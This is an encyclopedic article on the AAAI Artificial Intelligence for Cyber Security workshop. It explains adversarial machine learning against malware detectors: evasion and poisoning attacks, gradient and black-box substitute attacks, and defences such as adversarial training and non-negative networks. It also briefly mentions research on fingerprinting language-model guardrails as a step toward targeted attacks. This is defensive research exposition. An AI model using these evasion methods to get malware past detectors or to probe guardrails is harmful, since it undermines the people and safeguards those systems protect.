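# Adversarial machine learning and the security of AI systems at the AAAI workshop on Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Security (AICS)

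## The workshop and how AI systems became a target in it

Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Security (AICS) is a one-day research workshop held during the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Since 2016, researchers from universities, government laboratories and companies have presented work there on using AI to protect computers and networks, such as by recognising malicious software or spotting unusual traffic. Some of them also study attacks on the AI itself and defences against those attacks, a field called adversarial machine learning.

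### Who runs it and where the papers go

David Martinez, William Streilein, Kevin Carter and Arunesh Sinha chaired the first workshop, in Phoenix, Arizona, on 12 February 2016. Martinez and Streilein came from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre in Massachusetts that works largely for the US Department of Defense, and the laboratory's staff have helped organise the workshop ever since. They were four of the six organisers in 2018, according to *AICS 2018*, the call for papers on the conference-management site EasyChair, and three of eight by 2024. Ankit Shah's call for submissions, *The AAAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Security (AICS)*, lists the other five as coming from the National Security Agency, the Laboratory for Physical Sciences, the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton and two universities. Most of these employers assume that they face an adversary. Of the four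 founders, only Sinha was still among the eight co-chairs in 2026, according to Abbasi-Asl, Ali and colleagues, in *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2026 AAAI Conference*.

AAAI published the early papers itself as technical reports. Martinez, Streilein and colleagues (2016) edited the first, *Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Security, Papers from the 2016 AAAI Workshop*, and a second followed in 2017. The organisers later moved to arXiv, an open repository for research papers, where the entries for 2019, 2020 and 2022 are indexes to each year's workshop. According to AAAI's 2022 call, the society did not publish workshop proceedings, and authors could still submit an accepted paper to another conference. In 2024 the organisers kept a later deadline for "unloved" papers from the main AAAI conference. An AICS paper may therefore be an early version or a second attempt, and it's best to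 read its results with that in mind.

### Malware classifiers and how to fool them

The standard example of an AI system under attack is the malware classifier, a learned model that labels a file as malicious or harmless, or assigns it to a type of malware. A training program fits the model's rules to a large collection of labeled files, so nobody writes them by hand.

The model usually works on a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarizes the file. For example, a feature might be 1 if the program makes a given system call (a request to the operating system, such as to open a file or a network connection) and 0 if it doesn't. With *d* such features, a file becomes a point *x* in {0,1}^*d*, and the classifier is a function *f* that maps *x* to a label.

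A toy example with invented numbers shows where this goes wrong. Suppose a classifier checks for system calls A, B, C and D. It adds 2 points each for A and B, subtracts 1 each for C and D, and labels any total above 2.5 malicious. Malware that makes only calls A and B scores 4, so the classifier catches it.

The malware's author then adds calls C and D, which don't change what the program does. The score falls to 2 and the label changes to harmless. This is an evasion attack, in which an attacker changes an input after training so that the model mislabels it. The changed input is an adversarial example. The author could not delete A and B because the malware needs them to work, and this restriction matters a great deal in security. The manipulation set, *M(x)*, contains the versions of a file *x* that an attacker can make without breaking what the file does. An evasion attack on malicious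 file *x* succeeds if some *x′* in *M(x)* has *f(x′)* = harmless.

A poisoning attack happens earlier, during training. Suppose the company that trains this classifier collects files from the public, and an attacker submits many harmless programs that make calls A and B. Those calls now look less suspicious, so the next round of training lowers their scores from 2 points each to 1. The original malware, unchanged, now scores 2 and passes. The attacker has changed *f* by tampering with the training data.

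Malware authors always control their own files, so they can always try evasion. Poisoning requires a way to influence the training data, which is harder to get, but it does wider damage because every file the model labels afterwards is in doubt, including files with no connection to the attacker. It is also harder to clean up, since the defender has to find the bad data and retrain the model.

How well either attack works depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model. In the toy case, that means all four point values and the threshold, so they can easily work out that C and D are worth adding. A grey-box attacker knows only part of the model, perhaps which calls count but not how much. They can train a substitute model on similar files and find changes that fool it, which may also fool the real one. A black-box attacker sees only the labels the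 model returns, and has to submit one variant after another and watch for the label to change. Anyone who can buy an antivirus product has at least this much access.

If no white-box attacker can beat a model using a given set of manipulations, no grey-box or black-box attacker can either, because they know less. A model that withstands black-box attackers may still be beaten by attackers who know more, and secrets about a model tend to leak.

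### Two aims under one name

"Artificial intelligence for cyber security" literally means using AI to defend computers. The founders seem to have meant it that way, since *Teaming with the AI Cyber Warrior* (Streilein, 2018) described AICS as a forum for sharing experience in "applying AI to Cyber Security". Defending the AI is a second aim, and other organisers have kept it separate from the first. NITRD, the US government's programme for coordinating computing research, planned a workshop in 2019 with a separate heading for improving the security of AI. The organisers of AISEC 2026, in Trento, put both aims in its title, *The International Workshop on Security for AI Systems and AI for Systems Security*.

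The AICS organisers never made that split, which is reasonable because a malware classifier exists to protect a computer, so whoever fools the classifier has also got past the computer's defences. A security product therefore has opponents from the day it ships. This isn't true of most other uses of machine learning. Few people stand to gain from tricking an app that sorts holiday photos, for example.

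Still, work can serve one aim without serving the other. A language model that helps an analyst sort through alerts serves the first even if nobody has checked whether an intruder could mislead it. A proof that an image recogniser will tolerate a certain amount of blur serves the second, even if no computer network is involved.

AICS was never the only venue for research on the security of AI systems. AISec, a separate workshop with a similar name, already had a "secure learning" community in 2016, when Freeman, Mitrokotsa and Sinha reported a recent surge of activity in it in *Proceedings of the 2016 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security Workshop*. Sinha also co-founded AICS. AAAI itself hosted a workshop called Engineering Dependable and Secure Machine Learning Systems alongside AICS in 2018 and 2019, according to the programmes in *Reports of the Workshops of the 32nd AAAI Conference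 on Artificial Intelligence* and *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2019 AAAI Conference*. If AICS had little on attacks against AI in a given year, that is therefore weak evidence that researchers had lost interest in the subject, since they may have presented their work at another workshop.

### The second aim, year by year

Judging from the nine titles in AAAI's contents list, *Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Security*, nobody presented an attack on a learned model at the 2016 workshop. The speakers used AI to describe families of malware, work out who was behind an attack, configure honeypots (decoy machines that attract intruders) and model how people handle passwords. *Reports of the 2016 AAAI Workshop Program* (Albrecht, Bouchard and colleagues, 2016) records a keynote in which Robert Laddaga of Vanderbilt University argued that AI would inevitably improve attackers as well as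 defenders. The closing panel thought the biggest challenge was that the domain changes too quickly to model well. It changes partly because attackers deliberately alter their behaviour, which is the problem adversarial machine learning starts from.

Attendance rose by 44 percent in 2017, and several speakers now discussed adversaries who adapt. Anderson, Barták and colleagues (2017), in *Reports of the Workshops of the 31st AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, describe a paper on detecting spam while still correctly classifying users who modify their behaviour to avoid detection. Modifying behaviour in this way is evasion, or very close to it. Another paper dealt with an adversary who escapes notice by mounting attacks that cause erroneous alerts. This adversary targets the defender's procedure for ranking alerts, which need not be a learned model. Panellists from industry added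 that AI security tools could never be infallible.

The organisers chose connected devices and mobile phones as the theme for 2018. Their list of topics included anomaly detection, game theory and the economics of security, but not attacks on learning systems. Researchers submitted such work anyway. Of the ten papers in AAAI's 2018 list, *Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Security*, two have titles about evading or attacking classifiers, one of them by black-box means. A third, *Deceitful Attacks in Security Games*, concerns a defender who has limited protection to divide among several targets. Three of the ten papers therefore dealt with misleading the defender's model or strategy.

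The workshop made this subject its theme in 2019. Its emphasis that year was on techniques "to attack and defend machine learning systems", according to *WVU researcher named Challenge Problem Winner in Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Security*, a news item in West Virginia University's WVU Today. The organisers also set a competition to build malware classifiers that resisted evasion.

For 2020 the organisers shifted the workshop's main focus from attacks on AI systems to human-machine teaming, meaning how human operators and AI tools can work together on security problems. Ross, Sinha and colleagues (2020) set out that theme in *Proceedings of the Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Security (AICS) Workshop 2020* without mentioning attacks on the AI.

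In 2022 the attacks came back in a humbler role, as a reason why customers were not buying. The emphasis that year was on practical deployment, with a special interest in biomedicine. Holt, Raff and colleagues (2022), in *Proceedings of the Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Security (AICS) Workshop at AAAI*, gave five reasons why organisations in the real world still made little use of AI for security:

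- nobody certifies AI for security use
- few researchers had formally studied practical limits such as power, memory and storage
- the systems have known vulnerabilities, such as evasion and poisoning attacks
- analysts don't get meaningful explanations
- analysts don't trust the results

The reasons are related. An analyst who knows that an intruder can manipulate the system has good reason to distrust it, and a certificate would be of little use if it did not cover evasion. The organisers' topics for 2022 also included "AI assurance and securing AI systems", as well as attacks on biomedical datasets and defences for them.

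In 2024 the theme was generative AI, including large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots. Shah's call invited work on both the application of these models to security and "adversarial attacks on such models". The topics ranged from foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks) to deception in learning and the weaknesses of explanation techniques. That last topic follows from the 2022 complaint about explanations: if analysts rely on an explanation to decide whether to trust a label, an attacker has a motive to tamper with the explanation too. Oddly, the organisers again listed reasons for the slow adoption of AI in security but this time left out evasion and poisoning. They kept the practical constraints and poor explanations, and also cited a lack of formal guarantees.

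In 2025 the workshop's theme was the second aim alone. AAAI (2024) announced the emphasis as "Security of AI-enabled Systems", which it defined as the strategies, tools and practices that protect such systems from adversarial attacks, data breaches and model manipulation. Even then, the organisers opened their call with the application of AI to security problems, as they had in other years, and kept "AI in Cyber Security" on the list of topics. Alon, Annunziata and colleagues note in *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2025 AAAI Conference* that the organisers filed no formal report, so it is hard to know how far the talks in Philadelphia followed the theme, and the call may be a poor guide to the programme, as it was in 2018.

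By contrast, the Singapore meeting of 26 January 2026 has a full account of the day but no clear single theme. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's event listing, *Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Security 2026*, mentions a particular focus on human-machine teaming, but this looks like wording left over from 2020. Abbasi-Asl and colleagues describe a field expanding in two directions, towards more rigorous assurance of systems that learn and towards the use of language models in everyday security work.

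Both aims were well represented. For using AI in security, speakers presented agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, for both offensive and defensive work. Eugene Lim of Singapore's Government Technology Agency described how practitioners already use language models to find vulnerabilities. For defending AI, one paper covered training image classifiers with certified limits on the harm that a class of image changes can do. Another dealt with membership inference, in which an attacker examines a trained model to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. This differs from evasion and poisoning because the attacker learns private information without changing anything.

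Abbasi-Asl and colleagues studied how to identify which guardrail a system uses, which they call a stepping stone to more targeted attacks. Guardrails are the filters and rules that developers put around a language model to block harmful requests and answers. This work fits the older vocabulary of malware classifier research better, because an attacker who identifies the guardrail has moved from a black-box to a grey-box attack.

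Sun Jun of Singapore Management University argued in the other keynote that guarantees of safe behaviour would depend on precise, checkable properties and clearly specified threat models. A threat model for a malware classifier has to cover at least which changes the attacker can make to a file and how much the attacker knows about the classifier.

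## Evasion: inputs changed so that a classifier mislabels them

In an evasion attack on a file *x* with true label *y*, the attacker searches the manipulation set *M(x)* to find

*x′* in *M(x)* such that *f(x′)* ≠ *y*.

Malware authors usually want the model to label a malicious file harmless, but evasion also includes getting it to label one type of malware as another.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding what belongs in *M(x)*. Researchers who work on images let *M(x)* be every image within a small distance *ε* of the original, ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ *ε*, because a picture whose pixels have barely changed is still the same picture. For programs, distance is a poor guide to whether two of them do the same thing. Park and Yener (2020) point out in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* that changing a single byte can leave a program with a bad instruction. Yet adding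 a large block of data that the program never uses can leave its behavior unchanged.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out four requirements for changing a program to evade a classifier. The attacker needs a way to make the change automatically, and the changed program must still do its job. It should also look plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive routine processing, such as a tool that strips out unused code. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers run the same tests on the original and the changed version and compare the results.

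### A worked example

Suppose a detector checks a file for four features and computes

score = 2*a* + 1.5*b* − 1*c* − 1.5*d*,

where each letter is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. It flags any file that scores above 1.5. A piece of malware with features (1,1,0,0) scores 3.5, so the detector flags it. Its author adds *d*, which is common in harmless programs, and the score drops to 2.0. Adding *c* as well brings it to 1.0, and the malware passes.

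Deleting *a* would break this malware, so (0,1,0,0) is not in *M(x)*. Without that constraint, an attacker who minimised distance would delete *a*, because it takes one change instead of two and lowers the score to exactly 1.5, which isn't above the threshold.

Many researchers approximate *M(x)* for malware with an add-only rule, under which a 0 may become a 1 but never the reverse. The rule is a little too strict. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, Podschwadt and Takabi (2019) discuss attacks that also delete features. They reason that an attacker could rewrite the malware to do the same job without those features, but note that this would take a great deal of effort.

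### From a feature vector to a working file

So far the attacker has changed only a list of four numbers. To infect anything, they still need a file that matches the list.

Pierazzi and colleagues write *φ* for the procedure that turns a file *z* into a feature vector *x*. This procedure is easy to run but usually impossible to reverse, because many different files share one vector and some vectors match no working file. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

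Changing one feature of a program also tends to change others. Adding a system call may mean adding code to prepare its inputs, and that code has features of its own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as *η*. An attacker who aims for *x* + *δ* ends up with *x* + *δ* + *η*.

In the example, suppose the code that supplies *d* also brings in a fifth feature, which adds 0.75 points to the detector's score. The attacker's calculation still gives 1.0, but the real file scores 1.75 and the detector flags it. Side effects can also help the attacker, and it's generally hard to predict whether they will help or hurt.

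### How gradients find the changes

Anyone can solve the four-feature example by hand. The main Android dataset that Podschwadt and Takabi used has about 550,000 features, so attackers need a method of search. The usual one relies on the gradient, ∇*f*, which lists how fast the score would rise as each feature rose. (Here *f* stands for the score before the detector applies its threshold.) The attacker repeatedly steps in the opposite direction:

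*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ − *ε*ₜ ∇*f*(*x*ₜ),

where *ε*ₜ is the size of the step, and stops once the label changes. In the example the gradient is (2, 1.5, −1, −1.5) everywhere. Small steps make no sense for features that are either present or absent, so the attacker switches on the missing feature with the most negative entry, then recalculates. This picks *d* first and *c* second.

To measure how much the gradient helps, Podschwadt and Takabi trained a neural network on 500 of the Android features and attacked it under the add-only rule. Additions chosen by gradient got 33 percent of the malware past the detector, with about two features changed on average. Random additions got 6 percent past it, barely more than the 5.6 percent it missed without any attack. On a second dataset of 398 apps, the gradient attack succeeded every time. Another of their twelve attacks succeeded 77 percent of the time on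 the small dataset and never on the large one. Results varied so much between datasets that a single success rate is hard to interpret.

### When a failed attack proves little

A low success rate can also mean that the attack was poor. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017), a paper at the 2018 workshop, examines when gradient search fails. Its main target is a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, a classifier that scores a new input *x* by its similarity to stored training examples. The similarity to example *x*ᵢ is exp(−*γ*‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖²), so *γ* controls how quickly similarity falls with distance.

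When *γ* is large, an input that lies between two classes is similar to almost none of the training examples. The score there is nearly flat, so the gradient is close to zero and the search stalls or moves in the wrong direction. Han and Rubinstein tried to turn handwritten 3s into 4s within 30 steps. They always succeeded at *γ* = 0.01 but only 15 percent of the time at *γ* = 0.125. The classifier was 99.5 percent accurate on unaltered digits in both cases, so the larger *γ* appears to hinder the attack without reducing accuracy.

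Raising *γ* looks much less like a defense after experiments with all ten digits. Increasing it from 0.05 to 0.5 cut the attack's success rate from about 92 percent to 24 percent, because the attack lowered the current digit's score without making sure that another digit's score overtook it. A revised attack instead reduced the ratio of the top score to the runner-up's score. It succeeded against the *γ* = 0.5 models 100 percent of the time, with changes about as large as those in the earlier successes.

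The classifier that had withstood three quarters of the attacks was therefore easy to fool. An attack's success rate is only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, and someone who tested this model only with ordinary gradient search would have thought it far safer than it was.

On a second set of digits, from US postal envelopes, the new attack raised the success rate only from 38 to 71 percent. It also doesn't apply when there are just two classes, as in a spam filter or a simple malware detector. Raising *γ* in a spam filter cut the success rate for disguising spam from 42 to 13 percent, but the paper includes no stronger attack to test whether that protection is real, and given the results on the digits, it would be rash to rely on it.

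### Attacking a detector from outside

Han and Rubinstein mostly assumed a white-box attacker. In *Black-Box Attacks against RNN based Malware Detection Algorithms*, also at the 2018 workshop, Hu and Tan (2017) assumed an attacker who doesn't know the detector's structure or weights. Their targets were recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, in this case the system calls that a program makes as it runs.

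Researchers collected behaviour records for 180 programs, 70 percent of them malicious, and built six versions of a malware detector. They then trained a substitute network to imitate the detector's answers, and used it to train another network that inserts irrelevant function calls into a program's sequence of calls. They never removed calls, since that might stop the program working. On programs held back for testing, the detectors caught 91 to 94 percent of the original malware but only 0.5 to 12 percent of the altered versions. The attacker and the defender had trained on different programs, so keeping the training data secret would not have helped much.

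The test set had only 36 programs, a fifth of the 180, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. Hu and Tan also altered recorded sequences of calls rather than the programs themselves, so their result applies only to feature vectors.

Practising on a substitute also worked for Han and Rubinstein. The changes they worked out on one support vector machine succeeded 65 to 72 percent of the time against another trained on different digits. Work on identifying a language model's guardrail, presented at the 2026 workshop, raises a similar worry, since an attacker who knows which guardrail is in use may be able to practise on a copy.

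### MalConv, a detector that became a standard target

The 2018 workshop also included *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017), which introduced MalConv, a detector that attackers would spend years trying to evade. MalConv is a neural network that takes in the raw bytes of a Windows program, up to about two million of them, so nobody has to choose its features by hand. It first turns each byte into a short list of learned numbers. Then 128 filters scan the file in blocks of 500 bytes, and the network keeps only each filter's strongest response, wherever in the file it occurs. The final layers use these 128 responses to classify the program as malicious or benign.

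Raff and colleagues trained it on 400,000 files, half of them malicious, and tested it on two collections from different sources. Its accuracy, giving equal weight to malicious and harmless files, was 88.1 percent on the public collection and 89.6 percent on one from an antivirus company. Training on two million files took a month and raised these figures to 94.0 and 90.9 percent. An older method, based on short exact strings of bytes, got worse on both collections with the larger training set.

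That older method also had an obvious weakness, because changing one byte in a string removes the feature. Raff and colleagues wrote that MalConv would take "considerably more work to circumvent". They gave a reason but didn't test the claim by attacking the model.

Others did. Park and Yener name MalConv as a popular target, and the most recent results are bad for it. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, compared 30 Windows malware detectors using altered malware files, made with changes designed to keep the programs working. The simulated attacker saw only the detector's output and could query it at most 500 times per file. Five of the detectors show the range:

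| Detector | What it takes in | F1 on unaltered files | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER GBDT | Features designed by experts | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn | 100 KB of raw bytes | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| MalConv | 2 MB of raw bytes | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| NGramConv | 500 KB of raw bytes | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| ResNet18 | The file redrawn as an image | 0.97 | 0.01 |

F1 combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Robustness is roughly the detection rate averaged over attacks of increasing size, from small edits to megabytes of added content. The five detectors perform almost identically on unaltered files, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would not learn that some of them detect far less malware under attack.

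MalConv probably scores low partly because its filters respond to harmless-looking content anywhere in a file, including content an attacker has added. BBDnn's high score may be partly luck, as Ponte and colleagues acknowledge, because much of the added content falls outside the 100 KB it takes as input. All 30 models were trained on files dated 2017 or earlier, so the scores apply to published designs, not to the antivirus products now on sale.

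### Do attacks on feature vectors overstate the danger?

Many published attacks never produce a file. Park and Yener rightly say that a feature vector which evades detection poses "no immediate threat". Making real files is also hard. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* reports repeated difficulty in 2026 getting existing generators of altered malware to work reliably, and many of the resulting samples fooled only the weaker classifiers.

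The objection is a good one against Hu and Tan's result, and against any paper that treats a changed vector as a finished attack, but it is a much weaker reason to ignore feature vectors. Pierazzi and colleagues proved that an attack on a real file can exist only if an attack on its feature vector exists under the corresponding restrictions. A defender who shows that no permitted change to the vector evades the classifier has therefore shown the same for the file. This is useful because vectors are much easier to reason about than programs.

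The proof helps only if the restrictions are loose enough. If a defender assumes that attackers can only add features, the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the malware to remove one. Researchers also often cap the number of features an attacker may change (Podschwadt and Takabi allowed 25 in their main gradient attack), but a malware author has no reason to respect the cap. Experiments on feature vectors can therefore also understate the danger.

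Pierazzi and colleagues then tested the objection by building real Android apps. Using a dataset of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, they attacked a well-known detector and a hardened version that forces attackers to change more features. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of both. Leaving aside apps on which their software crashed, they made an evasive version of every malicious app the detectors had originally caught, typically within minutes. The changed apps installed and started on an emulator, but this basic check doesn't exercise everything an app can do.

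Some later attacks avoid the inverse-mapping problem. *REPLICANT* (2026) describes attacks that start with program changes whose effects on the features are already known, so nobody has to translate a vector back into a file. Attackers usually can't use the gradient when they work on real files, and *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that such attacks are almost always black-box for this reason. The attacks in EXE-Bench were also black-box, yet 500 queries per file were enough to seriously weaken most of the detectors.

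Production systems can also be vulnerable. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports an attack on Magika, a Google classifier that identifies a file's type so that the system can send it to the right malware scanner. Running every scanner on every file would be too slow and expensive. Gmail relied on Magika to choose scanners for some types of file. The researchers produced malware samples that Magika misidentified, so the system could send them to a scanner not designed to recognise them, and an attacker would never have to fool the specialised scanner.

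## Robustness and certified defences

A classifier is robust to the extent that it keeps giving the right label when an attacker changes the input. Researchers usually measure this by running published attacks against the model and counting how many succeed. A harder test, and one closer to what a real antivirus product faces, is to let someone else attack the model with methods the defender hasn't seen. A model that passes either test may still be vulnerable to an attack nobody tried, as Han and Rubinstein found when they revised their attack.

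A certified defence comes with a proof. For a malicious file *x*, the proof shows that

*f(x′)* = malicious for every *x′* in *M(x)*.

This covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they stay within the manipulation set *M(x)*.

The organisers of the 2022 workshop complained that nobody certifies AI for security use, but they appear to have meant official approval of a product rather than a proof of robustness. A product could be approved without such a proof, and a provably robust model may be too inaccurate to be approved.

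### The 2019 challenge

For the 2019 workshop, MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran a competition in which the defenders knew nothing about the attacks. The University of Texas at San Antonio (UTSA, 2019) reported that the competition was the first AICS challenge on adversarial learning, that over 300 participants attempted it, and that each team had the test data for one week.

*A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports using 12,536 training samples and 3,133 test samples. All were Windows malware of five types: viruses, worms, trojans, adware and packed malware, which is compressed or encrypted to hide its contents. The data included no harmless files, so an attack succeeded if the model named the wrong type.

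Teams received only feature vectors, not the files. The 106,428 features covered the system calls that each program made as it ran, including sequences of two or three calls. The organisers replaced each call with a number and used the same number throughout, so if 101, 102 and 103 stood for three calls, "101;102;103" stood for those calls in a row. Teams could tell that some features were related, but not what any of them represented, so they could not work out *M(x)*.

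The training set contained no adversarial examples. The test set mixed altered and unaltered samples without marking which were which. (The first version had negative values for some features, which would have given altered samples away, so the organisers revised it.)

The scoring took account of the imbalance in the data, in which the largest type had 8,678 training samples and the smallest had 512. For each type, F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of samples labelled as that type that belong to it, and *R* is the share of samples of that type that are labelled correctly. Macro F1 is the plain average of the five F1 scores, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. A model that put every training sample in the largest type would be right 69 percent of the time, but its macro F1 would be only about 16 percent.

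The organisers computed one macro F1 score for the unaltered test samples, *a*₁, and another for the attacked ones, *a*₂. The final score was their harmonic mean, 2*a*₁*a*₂/(*a*₁ + *a*₂). This falls well below the ordinary average when the two scores are far apart, so a team couldn't make up for a very low score on attacked samples by doing well on unaltered ones.

### The winning defence

Shouhuai Xu of UTSA led the winning team. Before they knew the result, Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware Samples*, described a defence built around adversarial training, which means training a model on the worst altered inputs that can be found as well as on the originals. In its general form, the defender chooses the network's parameters *θ* to minimise the average over the training data of

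*L*(*x*, *y*; *θ*) + max *L*(*x′*, *y*; *θ*), with the maximum taken over *x′* in *M(x)*.

*L* is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the true label *y*. The maximum represents the best attack, and the minimisation is the defender's response, so researchers call this min-max training. In practice, the two steps alternate. A gradient search finds an altered version of each sample on which the network does badly, then the training program adjusts *θ* so that the network does better on both the original and the altered sample.

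The four-feature detector from the section on evasion computes the score 2*a* + 1.5*b* − 1*c* − 1.5*d*. Adding both *c* and *d* to the malware (1,1,0,0) lowers its score the most and turns it into (1,1,1,1). Adversarial training would add that vector to the training data, labelled malicious, which pushes the weights on *c* and *d* up towards zero.

Nobody had told the team what *M(x)* was, so they trained on small changes of any kind, whether or not a real program would still work after them. They called this adversarial regularization in their 2020 paper. For each sample, they searched from five random starting points, took 55 gradient steps from each, and kept the most damaging result.

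They justified training against a white-box attacker with a bound. If an attacker's changes have size at most *η*, the loss changes by at most *η* times the steepest gradient within that range. The bound holds whether the attacker planned the changes on the real network or on a substitute, so it also covers grey-box attackers.

The team added several other protections. They converted every feature to 0 or 1 depending on whether it exceeded a threshold, so an attacker who inflates a count from 5 to 500 gains no more than one who raises it just past the threshold. They copied samples of the rarer types until each type had roughly 30 percent as many as the largest. Some of the networks (six according to the 2018 paper, four according to the 2020 paper) also included a denoising autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct an original sample from a corrupted one and so to ignore small disturbances.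 The final entry averaged the predictions of ten networks, each using a random half of the features.

It won with 88.30 on unaltered samples, 63.0 on attacked ones and a harmonic mean of 73.60. After the organisers released the correct labels, Li and colleagues trained new networks to see which parts of the defence had mattered:

| Defence | Macro F1, unaltered | Macro F1, attacked | Harmonic mean |
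|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain network) | 88.91 | 35.00 | 50.23 |
| Features converted to 0 or 1 | 87.99 | 35.47 | 50.56 |
| Adversarial regularization | 87.98 | 58.93 | 70.58 |
| Both | 87.87 | 59.87 | 71.22 |
| Five networks with both | 88.58 | 62.95 | 73.60 |

The last harmonic mean is 2 × 88.58 × 62.95 / (88.58 + 62.95) = 11,152.2 / 151.53 = 73.60. An arithmetic mean would have made the plain network look respectable, with a score of 62.

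Nearly all of the improvement comes from the third row, which combines several measures. Training on small changes raised the score under attack from 35.00 to 49.87. Starting each search from a version of the sample with up to 10 percent of its features scrambled brought it to 56.22, and copying samples of the rarer types brought it to 58.93. But the copying also cut plain accuracy on attacked samples from 77 to 72 percent, so whether it helped depends on which score is used.

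These later networks weren't tested blind, but the original entry was, and it scored almost the same. The defence clearly helped against attacks its designers had never seen, though it still misclassified a lot of malware. When training continued beyond about ten passes through the data, the loss on attacked samples rose sharply while the loss on unaltered ones barely moved. Li and colleagues concluded that the network was memorising the particular changes it had trained on.

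### How much it helps to know the attack

The same team tested their framework on Android apps, using data they had relabelled. This time the defenders knew which features an attacker could add or remove. An ensemble of five networks, with adversarial training and autoencoders, correctly labelled an average of 98.49 percent of attacked malware across 11 grey-box attacks and 89.14 percent across nine white-box attacks.

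Li and colleagues compare the 98.49 percent on the Android data with 76.02 percent in the workshop challenge and attribute the gap to not knowing the attack. The 76.02 is accuracy on the attacked samples alone, so it differs from the winning score of 73.60. The comparison is imperfect because the Android networks had only two labels to choose from and worked with different software and features. The Android data also allow a fairer comparison. Against one grey-box attack that only adds features, a network trained on the attacker's manipulation set scored 97.00 percent, while one trained on generic small changes scored 11.75 percent. The conclusion therefore seems right, although the comparison with the challenge is weak evidence for it.

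The averages also overstate the defence's robustness, because a white-box attacker will use whichever attack works best. The most effective of the nine attacks cut the accuracy of the ensemble, supposedly the strongest defence, to 73.63 percent. A single network with adversarial training alone scored 90.38 percent against the same attack.

The network trained on generic small changes scored 71.13 percent against the grey-box version of one attack but 91.50 percent against the white-box version, even though the white-box attacker knows more. Li and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, in which training makes the network's gradient useless to an attacker without removing the weakness. An attacker who develops the attack on a substitute network has a usable gradient and can still find the weakness.

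The more robust ensemble also did worse than the plain network on ordinary apps. Overall accuracy fell only from 99.28 to 97.54 percent, but the share of harmless apps wrongly flagged rose from 0.32 to 2.46 percent. For an app store that screens mostly harmless software, nearly eight times as many false alarms would be a serious nuisance.

Some of the attacked samples may not have worked as malware. The team rebuilt ten altered apps and ran them on an emulator. Five failed, compared with two of the ten originals.

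### Detectors with no negative weights

A much simpler idea leads to a proof. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, two of whom had helped to create MalConv, trained detectors in which no weight can be negative. Suppose a detector adds up *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ over all features and flags any file above a threshold. If an attacker can only add features, then *x′*ᵢ ≥ *x*ᵢ for every *i*, and the score changes by

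Σ *w*ᵢ(*x′*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ) ≥ 0,

because no term in the sum is negative. Additions can never lower the score, however many the attacker makes and however much they know about the detector.

In the four-feature example, setting the negative weights to zero leaves a score of 2*a* + 1.5*b*. The malware (1,1,0,0) scores 3.5, whatever features its author adds. But a harmless file with features (1,1,1,1), which previously scored 1.0 and passed, now also scores 3.5, so the detector flags it.

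Changing the weights would not avoid this, because the harmless file has the same features as the malware after its author adds *c* and *d*. Any detector that flags (1,1,0,0) and withstands additions must also flag (1,1,1,1), so the defender has to accept the false alarm, miss the malware or find better features.

Fleshman and colleagues applied the rule to MalConv and to a simpler detector that looks for short strings of bytes. They trained both on two million files, resetting any negative weight to zero after each training step, and then attacked them with full knowledge of the models:

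| Detector | Accuracy | Share of malware caught | Evasion rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1% | 97.2% | 95.4% |
| MalConv, no negative weights | 89.4% | 88.8% | 0.6% |
| Byte strings | 95.5% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Byte strings, no negative weights | 91.1% | 88.5% | 0% |

The hardened detectors missed more malware, whereas the one in the toy example raised more false alarms. The share of alarms that were correct hardly changed, but the hardened detectors missed about 11 percent of ordinary malware, compared with 1 to 3 percent for the originals. This is probably because training also sets the threshold. A detector that can't count signs that a file is harmless has to require more signs that it is malicious to avoid flagging harmless files, and some malware doesn't show enough of them. Fleshman and colleagues consider this a good trade-off, since security companies generally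 prefer a missed detection to a false alarm. The loss was larger for spam, where the rule cut accuracy on one collection of emails from 96.5 to 82.6 percent. Without the rule, however, adding just seven words was enough to get every spam message past the filter.

The 0.6 percent in the table should have been zero. MalConv pads short files to a fixed length with a special symbol, and because malware in the training data tended to be smaller than harmless software, the network had learned to treat padding as weak evidence of malware. When an attacker made a file longer, the new content displaced some of the padding and the score dropped. The proof covers only additions to the network's input, but this attack also removed padding from it. Giving the padding symbol no influence on the score is an easy fix, but nobody would have known to make it without attacking a detector that was supposed to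 be immune.

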